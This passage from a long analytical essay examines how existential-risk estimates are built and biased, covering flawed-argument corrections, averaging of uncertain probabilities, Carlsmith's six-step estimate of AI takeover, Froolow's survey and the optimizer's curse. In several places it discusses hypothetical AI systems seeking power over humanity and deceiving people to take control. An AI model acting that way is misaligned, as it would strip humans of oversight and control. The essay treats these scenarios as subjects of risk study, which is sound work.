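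The last factor matters more. Grilo based it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in an ordinary year. A reader objected that the calculation should instead use the chance of extinction in a year of worldwide famine. Grilo replied that humans short of food would be in roughly the same position as a typical mammal species in normal times. That may be true, but it is a guess, and five or six orders of magnitude of the estimate depend on it.

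Grilo's nuclear estimate uses the same one-in-a-million chance that a global food shortage would cause extinction. He multiplied it by a 1.3% annual chance of a nuclear attack and a 4.2% chance that an attack would lead to such a shortage, which gives 553 in a trillion. He took the geometric mean of this and a much lower figure derived from past wars. Because of this averaging, if the chance of extinction in a food shortage were 1,000 times higher, his supervolcano risk would rise 1,000-fold but his nuclear risk only 32-fold. Nuclear risk would then be about 5.5 times the supervolcano risk, down from 175 times. If the chance of extinction in a food shortage were 1 in 10, supervolcanoes would rank above nuclear war.

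### When the reasoning may be flawed

A calculated probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. In a paper published twelve years before *The Precipice*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this for very small risks. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

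P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure the calculation produces. P(X | not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose a report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

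Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its general theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, made before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Their example of a failed model comes from the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers expected four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one kind of lithium.

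Several measurements give a rough idea of how often such failures occur. One statistical analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. In their discussion of survivors' luck, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a probability of 1 in 200 million, but their own assumptions imply about 1 in 500 million. That error does not affect their conclusion, and many of the others were probably harmless too, so these rates are only a loose guide to how often an error would cause a risk estimate to miss a catastrophe.

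A flaw in the report could also mean that the risk is lower than its figure of 1 in a billion, but the true risk can be at most 1 in a billion lower, while it could be far more than that higher. Ord and colleagues also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take the report's figure at face value, the other 10% would raise the overall risk to about 1 in 10 million.

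### The case of the particle colliders

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared that its collisions could create a black hole or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists had responded to similar fears about an earlier American collider by calculating that the risk from one kind of dangerous matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is over a million times the calculated risk.

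Part of the safety case for the collider was that natural collisions at even higher energies had never destroyed the Earth or the moon. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this by using the ages of planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which still supported the original conclusion that the collider was safe.

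Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider would have to be. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths to run the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the report were 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument.

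That is the weakest part of their case. A flaw in a proof of safety returns us to the credence we would have had without the proof, and is not itself evidence of danger. For an untested way that a machine might destroy the planet, that credence could reasonably be well below 0.15%. Still, the paper shows that the dispute depends much more on this credence than on the physicists' tiny figure.

The report on black holes was better protected against a flaw in any one argument because it combined three. It argued that such black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate could not shed their electric charge, and that any that survived and shed their charge would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

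### How possible flaws change the gaps

The possibility of a flaw adds P(not A) × P(X | not A) to a risk, so the total cannot be lower than that product. By this standard, the figure of 1 in a billion for stellar explosions in Ord's own table looks too low. With the 2008 paper's illustrative numbers, a possible flaw would add 1 in a million. If the same addition applied to asteroids and comets, they would be only twice as dangerous as stellar explosions instead of 1,000 times. AI would be 100,000 times as dangerous as stellar explosions instead of 100 million. The gaps narrow because the addition greatly raises the smallest risk but barely changes one as large as 1 in 10.

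The effect depends on how large the risk would be if the argument failed. If the chance of a flaw were the same 1 in 1,000 but the risk given a flaw were only 1 in a million, the possibility of a flaw would add 1 in a billion to the estimate. That would double Ord's figure for stellar explosions and leave the gap between it and his figure for AI almost as large as before.

Grilo's estimates are much more sensitive to possible errors in his reasoning because they are so low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that his reasoning is flawed and that, if it is, Ord's figures are right. The table shows the ratio of AI risk to each of the other risks under these assumptions.

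| AI compared with | Ord | Grilo | Grilo, with a 10% chance that Ord is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 100 | 1.7 million | 110 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1,000 | 300 million | 1,100 |
| Asteroids and comets | 100,000 | 450 million | 110,000 |

A 10% chance that Ord is right is enough to restore nearly all of his ratios. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance would reduce the ratio between the risks from AI and nuclear war from 1.7 million to about 1,100.

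Grilo replied to a similar criticism that his estimate of the chance of extinction in a famine already allows for unknown dangers. He added that if the superforecasters were right about nuclear war, his model must have missed 99.9998% of the risk, which he would find very surprising. This is less surprising than it sounds, because even in the simple example of the 1-in-a-billion report, the possibility that the report is flawed accounts for 99.9% of the total risk. His better reply was that uncertainty alone does not make an outcome likely. The human body is complicated, but nobody should think a person is likely to grow ten metres tall. A critic therefore has to explain why the risk would be sizeable if Grilo's reasoning were wrong.

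The survival record limits how large natural extinction risks could be. Even if geologists are badly wrong about the effects of supervolcanic eruptions, humanity has lived through 2,000 centuries of them, so a total natural risk above 1 in 870 per century is unlikely. If a flaw in the estimate meant that the risk was at that limit, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would add about 1 in 870,000 to the estimate, and a 10% chance would add 1 in 8,700. Even if a flaw were certain, Ord's estimate of AI risk would be 87 times the limit, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would be about three times the limit.

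Nuclear war has no comparable record. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and the same 1-in-10 test applied to that period rules out only annual extinction risks above about 2.8%. Grilo's annual figure is about five billion times lower, and it rests entirely on his judgement about famine and his assumption that past wars are a good guide to a nuclear one.

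## What happens when uncertain values are averaged

Grilo's figure for nuclear war, 5.9 in a trillion per year, is the geometric mean of two estimates (the square root of their product). Their ordinary average would be at least 276 in a trillion, 47 times higher.

When uncertainty is wide, the typical value and the average can be several orders of magnitude apart, so an estimate can be right to an order of magnitude as one but not as the other. Ord's figure for AI is an average. He told Wiblin and colleagues to imagine the chance of an AI catastrophe that someone better informed than anyone alive today would give. Ord doesn't know that chance, so he spreads his estimate over a broad range of values and averages them.

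### Typical values and averages

Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the possible values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which statisticians call a lognormal distribution. Half the values lie below the median, but the mean, or ordinary average, is higher than the median:

mean = median × 10^(σ² ln 10 / 2),

where ln 10 is about 2.3.

| Log error σ | Mean divided by median | Mean if the median is 1 in 1,000 |
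|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.19% |
| 1 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 4,000% |

High values raise the mean much more than low values reduce it. At σ = 1, half of the mean comes from the about 1% of values that are more than 200 times the median.

Averaging uncertain values can reverse a ranking of risks. A risk with a median of 1 in 200 and σ = 0.5 has a mean of 0.97%. One with a median of 1 in 1,000 and σ = 1 has a mean of 1.4%, so it ranks higher by the mean despite its lower median.

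The last row of the table is impossible, because no probability can exceed 100%. With a median of 1 in 1,000 and σ = 2, the bell curve puts 6.7% of the values above 100%, and those values produce nearly all of the mean. The values below 100% contribute only 3.8 percentage points. If we discard the impossible values and rescale the rest, the mean is 3.8% / 0.933, or 4.1%. If we count them as 100% instead, they add 6.7 points and the mean is 10.5%. Applying the bell curve to the odds, which avoids the problem, gives about 8%. All three means are at least 40 times the median, but the highest is 2.6 times the lowest, only because the methods treat the top of the range differently.

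Someone could use the superforecasters' 0.38% as the middle of their own range for AI risk, and the spread among XPT participants, σ = 1.7, as its width. If they applied the bell curve to the odds, their average would be about 10%, the same as Ord's figure. More than half of that average would come from an 8% chance that the right figure is above 50%. This shows how much an average can depend on a part of the range for which there is hardly any evidence. It doesn't mean that Ord and the superforecasters agree, since each superforecaster had presumably already allowed for their own uncertainty.

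Ord gave a similar example from climate science. Researchers' estimates of the chance of extreme warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide depended on the shape of the distribution they assumed at the start. Critics took this as a reason to dismiss the high estimates. Ord found it alarming because it meant the data did not rule out extreme warming.

### What it means for a credence to be wrong

A bent coin has a definite chance of landing heads, which anyone can estimate by tossing it many times. An AI catastrophe has no known chance of this kind, and neither its happening nor its not happening would show that 10% was the wrong credence beforehand. The credence can still be wrong in the sense used so far, that better evidence would change it.

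In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) recommends a similar reading. It sounds odd for a person to be 50% sure that his own credence is above 90%, and makes more sense for him to be 50% sure that it would be above 90% if he thought about the question for six months.

On this reading, a person's present credence should be the ordinary average of the credences she might end up with. Suppose she expects a study to leave her credence at either 1% or 19%, with equal probability. Her credence now should be 10%. If she used the geometric mean, 4.4%, she would expect the study to raise her estimate on average, so she should raise it now.

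More evidence will still probably lower an average that depends on a few high values. If Ord's 10% is the mean of a range whose odds have σ = 1, the median is about 2.4%, and there is about a 75% chance that the right figure is below 10%. A better-informed person would probably think Ord's estimate too high even if he had made no mistake. The smaller chance of a large increase offsets the likely decrease.

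Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the large, uncertain estimates could change most with the least evidence. His 10% estimate for AI would fall to about 2.2% if he saw evidence that was five times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not. A single finding is less likely to change the asteroid estimate that much, at least for the part based on plotted orbits.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

Many estimates of AI risk, including Ord's, come from multiplying several uncertain judgements. In the interview he treated anything from 5% to 95% as a reasonable starting point for the chance of losing control to machines more intelligent than people. Multiplied by his 50% chance that people build such machines, that range would give a total of 2.5% to 47.5%.

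Carlsmith's report uses six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His 2021 numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how errors build up.

| Step | Carlsmith's credence |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
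| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power over people are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

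If every credence were ten percentage points lower, the total would be 1.6%. If each were ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, it would be 12.7%. Slight optimism at every step and slight pessimism at every step can therefore give totals that differ by a factor of eight. If each step were instead typically off by ten points in a random direction, the errors would partly cancel, and the total would typically be off by a factor of only about 1.6.

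Carlsmith found that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. When he entered a high value for every step, the result was about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He also describes three ways this method can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, which makes their credences for later steps too low if the steps tend to occur together. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the total. And the catastrophe could happen without all six steps, which makes the product a lower bound. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps and again got about 5%, but he had deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent.

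### A survey with answers from 1.6% to 17%

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow argued that analysts had overlooked how uncertainty affects a product of probabilities like Carlsmith's. Froolow asked 42 readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk for their credences in a version of the six steps, assuming that someone builds human-level AI. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Ord and two colleagues had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations.

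About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The distribution is lopsided because one low answer makes the product small, and no high answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

Froolow reported a headline risk of 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds converted back to a probability. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 products was 9.65%. The choice of average mattered in practice because Froolow was entering a contest in which a charitable fund offered prizes for changing its mind. The fund had put the risk at 15% and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its plans.

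Critics pointed out that 1.6% could not be the overall probability if the distribution was right. Froolow's results gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%, and those cases alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability. The same problem arises with a bet that pays $80 on a win and costs $20 on a loss, if the probability of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, which implies an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 9%, which implies an expected loss of $11. Someone who took many such bets would gain an average of $5 per bet.

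Froolow replied that the shape of the distribution matters more than any single average. If a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and a builder then reveals that one electrician's houses have a 50% chance and all the others 1%, the owner should find out who did the wiring. A 50% risk calls for rewiring or selling, and a 1% risk calls for very little. This is a good point about houses, because the owner can check which risk applies. But anyone can split a 10% risk into an equal chance of 9.9% and 10.1%, or of 1% and 19%. A distribution of probabilities is useful for planning only if we know what would make one of them right, and the survey didn't establish that.

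Taking each step's answer from a different person also separates answers that belong together. Suppose Aida gives 10% for each of the six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the average of their totals is 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 2.6%. The effect in the survey was smaller but still large. When Froolow multiplied each person's own six answers, the ordinary average of the totals was 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds was 2.3%.

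The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are forecasts by different people. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary average even then, if we think one expert is right but can't tell which. It also shows that the geometric mean can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

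One reply to that essay gives a counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket look like a bargain. Another reply points out that the tenth person is sometimes the only one who has looked up the answer. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the geometric mean of the odds has generally scored better than the ordinary average on yes-or-no questions. This evidence is useful, but those questions had known outcomes and most were not about tiny risks.

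No average works in every case. Suppose two experts both give a claim a 50% chance, then each finds independent evidence against it and moves to 25%. Their combined evidence justifies 10%, which is lower than either expert's figure. But the ordinary average is right when the numbers are possible values of a single probability, which is how Froolow treated the 5,000 products.

### Whether to start from a sceptical prior

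A wide range of possible values produces a high average only if the high values deserve some weight. Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers, noticed that Ord generally rates a risk higher the less precedent it has. Ord agreed, and explained that a long record usually provides evidence that a risk is low. Scientists could rule out extinction from a nuclear winter if they knew it would kill only a certain number of people, but they are still too uncertain to do so.

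Koehler suggested the opposite approach: starting with a low prior probability and raising it only for strong evidence. Ord associated this with a scientific tradition that puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the surprising claim. He thought the rule might serve a social purpose, such as preventing false alarms, but that it is "just not how rationality behaves". He argued that people should start from whatever seems realistic. Typical AI researchers put the chance of developing machines more intelligent than people this century at about 50%, and he saw no reason to assume that humanity would almost certainly stay in control of them.

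With so little evidence, the starting estimate largely determines the answer. Suppose one person starts with a 10% probability that AI is dangerous and another starts with 0.01%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. The first person moves to 53% and the second to about 0.1%. The second person would need evidence more than 1,000 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not to reach Ord's 10%.

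The philosopher William MacAskill has used a sceptical prior to question whether this century is unusually important. If humanity might last a million centuries, the chance that this one is the most influential could start at one in a million, and vague evidence about this century might not raise it much. Ord replies that the prior should favour early centuries, because some events, such as extinction, can happen only once, so an early one prevents any later one. He also notes that about 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which suggests a prior closer to 1 in 20.

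Someone who is 90% confident in MacAskill's prior and 10% confident in Ord's should start at about 1 in 200, because the higher figure dominates the arithmetic average, just as the chance of a flawed calculation can dominate a tiny calculated risk. A weighted geometric mean would give about 3 in a million. Ord admits that his prior, applied to the past, implies that the most influential time has almost certainly already happened, which he doesn't believe.

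Koehler also objected that Ord's approach could justify worrying about almost anything, since people are most uncertain about dangers they haven't thought of. Wiblin added that everyone would then have to work on whatever they understood least. Ord accepted that uncertainty alone is not enough to justify worry, and he would be much less concerned about AI without two further arguments. One is that humanity owes its control over other species to something like intelligence. The other is that a system pursuing a goal could have reasons to deceive people and take control from them.

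This answers the objection, but it leaves open how much weight the arguments deserve. If they justify a 1-in-5 chance that the risk from AI is 50%, the average is at least 10%, whatever the other possible values are. If they justify only a 1-in-500 chance, they contribute 0.1% to the average, which is the same as Ord's figure for nuclear war.

Dangers that nobody has thought of are even harder to weigh. Ord puts unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30. He argues that the figure shouldn't be much lower, because people 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to predict what now look like the greatest risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he was less able to explain why it shouldn't be higher.

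## Why the top-ranked risk tends to be overestimated

AI ranks first in Ord's table. The top item in a list of rough estimates has probably been overestimated, even if the person who made the list was no more likely to guess too high than too low.

Suppose two risks are both 1 in 1,000, and each estimate has an independent error with σ = 1 order of magnitude. The larger estimate is too low only if both are, so it is too high 75% of the time. On average it is 0.56 orders of magnitude too high, a factor of 3.7. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They had in mind someone like an executive who picks the investment with the highest estimated value and is, on average, disappointed.

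The effect weakens as the true gap d grows, because error is then less likely to decide which risk ranks first. For two risks, the one that ranks first is too high by an average of

0.56σ × e^(−d²/(4σ²))

orders of magnitude. With σ = 1, this is a factor of about 2.75 for a tenfold gap, 1.6 for a hundredfold gap and almost nothing for a gap of 100,000. With σ = 2, a hundredfold gap still leaves the top estimate too high by a factor of 7.6.

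The overestimate grows with the number of options compared. When all the options are equally good, the best-looking of three is overestimated by 0.85σ on average, and the best-looking of 30 by about 2σ, according to figures quoted by Muehlhauser (2011) in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If σ is one order of magnitude, these are factors of 7 and 100. The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give results for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbours are one σ apart, the average overestimate is 0.54σ, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. When they are three σ apart, the figures are 0.07σ and 98%.

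The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is expecting too much from a choice, and that the choice itself may still be good. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best one to choose. In that case, the curse mainly affects the estimated size of the top risk rather than its rank, so Ord's 10% for AI could be far too high even if AI is the largest risk.

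### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior, a description of how large such values usually are. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the true risks follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. After an estimate whose logarithm is x, with log error σ, the most likely value of the true logarithm is

m + (x − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

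Shrinkage multiplies the estimate's distance from the prior by τ²/(τ² + σ²). If the true risks vary much more than the errors do, this fraction is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. If τ and σ are equal, the fraction is one half, so with a prior median of 1 in a million, an estimate of 1 in 100 would shrink to 1 in 10,000.

Estimates with the same σ all shrink by the same fraction and keep their order. If some are noisier than others, the noisier ones shrink more, which can change the order.

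A company that runs many online experiments can estimate τ from its past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tested a method of this kind at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods did. Nobody has a comparable record of past extinctions. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes this objection and describes the analyst's attempt to guess the chance that someone will simulate a whole human brain on a computer within the analyst's lifetime. The analyst first guessed 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. A prior chosen this way is hardly better than the estimate it is supposed to correct.

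That is a good reason to distrust any precise correction, but leaving the estimates uncorrected gives the same answer as assuming that τ is far larger than σ.

### A simulation with 100 threats

titotal tried to measure the curse for existential risks in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026). The simulation works like this:

1. Draw the true risks of 100 threats from a power law with exponent 2 and a minimum of 1 in 10 million. The share of threats above a given level then falls tenfold each time the level rises tenfold.
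2. Multiply each risk by a random error factor with σ = 2, and reduce any estimate above 100% to 100%.
3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and divide that estimate by the threat's true risk.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

The median overestimate was a factor of 60,000. Typically, the top threat appeared to have about a 1 in 100 chance of destroying humanity when the true chance was around 1 in a million. In one run, the top estimate was 6.64% and the true risk was 0.00002%.

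With 10 threats instead of 100, the overestimate fell to about 1,000, and with 1,000 threats it rose to about a million. Ord's table has eight specific threats, but titotal argues that threats people considered and dismissed also count, since a different error could have put them on the list. Each increase of 1 in σ multiplied the overestimate by roughly 100. Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 made little difference, but lowering it to 1.5 noticeably reduced the overestimate. Even a researcher whose optimism lowered every estimate by a factor of 1,000 still overestimated the top threat by more than a factor of ten.

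titotal also ran a version with two kinds of threat. Half were well evidenced, with σ = 1, and half were speculative, with σ = 2, but the true risks in both halves came from the same power law. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-evidenced one. In truth, the well-evidenced one was four times as dangerous. titotal points out that Ord puts AI at only 100 times the risk of nuclear war, so if he thought his AI figure was much the shakier of the two, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger. titotal does not say that Ord should conclude this.

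The comparison depends on giving both threats the same prior. This assumption is hard to defend for AI and natural disasters, because humanity's survival record puts a plausible upper bound only on natural risks. The assumption is more reasonable for AI and nuclear war.

### How far apart the true risks are

A power law with exponent 2 has a long tail on an ordinary scale, but it is narrow when measured in orders of magnitude. The base-10 logarithms of its values have a standard deviation of 1/((α − 1) ln 10) for an exponent α, which is 0.43 for α = 2. The errors in the simulation have a standard deviation of 2, so the shrinkage formula should keep less than 5% of an estimate's distance from the prior. Ranking threats under these conditions is little better than ranking them at random, and the two spreads titotal chose lead to a huge overestimate of the top-ranked risk.

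Under the power law, the chance that one of two randomly drawn threats is more than R times as large as the other is 1/R, so only 1% of pairs differ by more than a factor of 100. In a list of 100 threats, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of them has a true risk above 1%, so an estimate of 10% would almost never be right. Jack_S, a commenter on the post, objected that the model excludes genuinely large risks by assumption.

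titotal set the minimum at 1 in 10 million partly so that the top estimates would look like the ones people publish. The resemblance between the simulated list and Ord's is therefore no evidence for the model.

Ord's defence of rough numbers instead depends on true risks differing by many orders of magnitude. The table gives the approximate median overestimate of the top-ranked risk if the logarithms of the true risks follow a bell curve. The figures ignore the 100% ceiling on probability.

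| True spread τ | Log error σ | 8 threats | 100 threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1 | 20 times | 200 times |
| 0.43 | 2 | 500 times | 70,000 times |
| 2 | 1 | 4 times | 13 times |
| 2 | 2 | 100 times | 3,000 times |

A wider spread among the true risks greatly reduces the overestimate, but it remains large when the estimates are very noisy. With τ = 2, someone who ranks eight threats will overestimate the top one by a factor of about 4 if σ = 1 and about 100 if σ = 2. The survey spreads given earlier, 1.7 for AI and 1.1 for nuclear war, lie between these two values.

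titotal bases the narrow spread on the sizes of earthquakes, wars, terrorist attacks and other destructive events, many of which roughly follow power laws with exponents between 2 and 3. titotal admits this is a weak argument, because the power laws relate small and large events of one kind, whereas a ranking of existential risks compares different kinds. The power laws also tend to break down. titotal cites a study of 15 natural phenomena in which only two clearly followed a single power law. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* reports that the curve for annual conflict deaths starts to fall abruptly above about 0.1% of the world's population, so extending it gives an astronomically low chance of extinction. If the curves for different hazards drop off at different points, their extinction risks could be much further apart than an exponent of 2 implies.

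titotal thinks a power law is, if anything, generous to people who rank threats, because its tail is longer than most. That is true of the extreme tail, but extreme multiples matter little when no probability can exceed 1. Under titotal's power law, about 1 threat in 2,000 is more than 1,000 times as large as the median. Under a bell curve of logarithms with τ = 2, it is about 1 in 15.

Measured frequencies give some support to the wider spread. Supervolcanic eruptions are about 7,500 times as common as impacts by ten-kilometre asteroids, and two random draws from titotal's power law would differ by that factor or more only once in 7,500 tries. But the two extinction risks could be closer together than these frequencies are, because an asteroid impact could be much more likely than an eruption to end humanity.

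Ord's own estimates suggest that τ is far above titotal's 0.43, but they do not settle the question. The logarithms of his eight specific risks have a standard deviation of 2.57, which reflects both real differences and errors. Subtracting the variance of the errors leaves τ at about 2.4 if σ = 1 and about 1.6 if σ = 2. However, eight values are a small sample. If they came from a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation would run from about 1.7 to 5.2, which includes the combined spread of about 2.05 that titotal's assumptions imply. Ord also did not pick his threats at random, and leaving out exploding stars would make the spread much smaller.

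Another commenter, dan.pandori, objected within hours of publication that the true threats in the model span about a factor of 100, while the errors span eight orders of magnitude. titotal responded by lowering both the exponent and σ to 1.5. In one run with these settings, the most dangerous threat was seven orders of magnitude worse than the least dangerous, but the top estimate was still about 10,000 times too high. That run was unusual, since the power law would produce so wide a range in only about 3% of runs, and the typical range is a little over four orders of magnitude. Over many runs, the median overestimate was more than a factor of 100. The curse therefore remains under less extreme assumptions, but the headline figure drops from 60,000 to the hundreds.

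titotal is frank about all this. The post says that the power law is the likeliest place for the argument to fail, that nobody can check the model against real extinctions, and that the true overestimate could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. titotal suggests asking a research group to rank threats whose probabilities are already known, which would at least test whether the curse is as strong as the model implies.

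### Shared errors, single estimates and earlier corrections

The simulation treats every error as independent. titotal expects that including correlations would weaken the curse overall, since a shared error can't push one threat to the top. With τ = 2, σ = 2 and eight threats, the overestimate caused by picking the highest estimate would fall from a factor of about 100 to about 4 if the errors had a correlation of 0.75. The shared error would still raise or lower every estimate.

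Many people who give a probability of AI catastrophe have never ranked it against other threats. titotal accepts that the curse would not affect an estimate for a threat chosen at random, but argues that AI was not chosen that way. People are asked about AI because others had already ranked it highly, and they may share the beliefs that led those others to overrate it. To show how this could happen, titotal cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, who in 1999 thought the greatest threat was a war fought with nanotechnology. He later decided it was AI, and his ideas spread through the movement in which Ord is prominent.

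Jack_S replied that several people had identified AI as a danger independently, often before anyone made numerical estimates, and that later researchers were persuaded by arguments. titotal's history explains how an overestimate could have spread, but it doesn't show that there was one.

titotal also concedes too much about single estimates. Nothing in the shrinkage formula depends on how many threats anyone ranked. If most threats are tiny and estimates are noisy, a lone estimate of 10% is probably too high, for the same reason that the top of a list is. What a lone estimator escapes is the bias on average, since some of the threats picked out of a hat would get estimates that are too low.

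New estimates by other people offer a rough check. If Ord's top figures are high partly by luck, a second group's estimates should fall further below those figures than below the rest. This is roughly what happened in the XPT, where the superforecasters' medians were much further below Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics than for nuclear war and natural risks. The same pattern would appear if Ord were right and the superforecasters underestimated the risks from new technology. The superforecasters also still ranked AI first.

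Ord may already have made this correction. The shrinkage formula applies to raw estimates, which equal the truth plus an error. A credence that already combines the evidence with a sensible prior doesn't need to be reduced further because it ranked first. titotal doubts that people who estimate existential risks make the adjustment, or that they would make it by the right amount. He contrasts them with GiveWell, which cut its estimate for deworming programmes by a factor of about 8 because so much depended on one trial. Someone might lower a first guess of 20% to 5% out of modesty, but that would be the right reduction only by luck.

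Ord rejects the rule of starting from a low prior, so his 10% may be a credence that properly weighs the evidence against a much higher prior than titotal's. If so, they disagree mostly about the prior, and we can't use the optimizer's curse to determine which prior is right.

### A noisy estimate and a firmer one

Suppose two threats have the same prior, with a median of 1 in a million and τ = 2, but the errors in their estimates are unequal. Someone estimates the first at 1 in 10 with σ = 2, and the second at 1 in 1,000 with σ = 1. The estimates match Ord's for AI and nuclear war, but the prior and errors are only illustrative.

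| | First threat | Second threat |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Log error σ | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the distance that survives | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Base-10 logarithm after shrinking | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| Median after shrinking | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Remaining uncertainty, in orders of magnitude | 1.41 | 0.89 |
| Mean, with values above 1 set to 1 | 2.0% | 0.21% |

The first estimate is five orders of magnitude above the prior median, and combining it with the prior halves that distance to 2.5 orders. The second is three orders above the prior median, and its distance shrinks by only a fifth, to 2.4 orders. The original estimates differ by a factor of 100, but the posterior medians differ by a factor of only 1.26, and the probability that the first threat is larger is just 52%.

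The means still differ by a factor of about ten. The remaining uncertainty, στ/√(σ² + τ²), is larger for the first threat, so its mean is further above its median. After shrinking, there is about a 4% chance that the first risk is above 10%, and those cases account for nearly 80% of its mean. The chance that the second risk is above 10% is about 1 in 550.

The medians and the means can even put the two threats in opposite orders, depending on the prior.

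| Prior median | Medians: first, second | Means: first, second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.32%, 0.063% | 8.2%, 0.51% |
| 1 in a million | 0.032%, 0.025% | 2.0%, 0.21% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0032%, 0.010% | 0.37%, 0.083% |

With a prior median of 1 in 100 million, the second threat's median is about three times the first's, so the second is more likely to be the larger threat. But the first threat's mean is more than four times the second's, and anyone who wants a credence for each catastrophe should use the means, as Smith and Winkler recommend, and rank the first threat higher.

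titotal's finding that the top well-evidenced threat is really four times as dangerous as the top speculative one compares medians, so it does not settle which has the higher mean. But the means depend heavily on how likely the prior makes very large risks, and evidence about that is especially scarce. With the prior median back at 1 in a million, counting every value above 10% as exactly 10% would lower the first threat's mean from 2.0% to 0.8%. It would barely change the second's, and the ratio between them would fall from ten to about four.

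## From the size of a risk to the share of effort it should get

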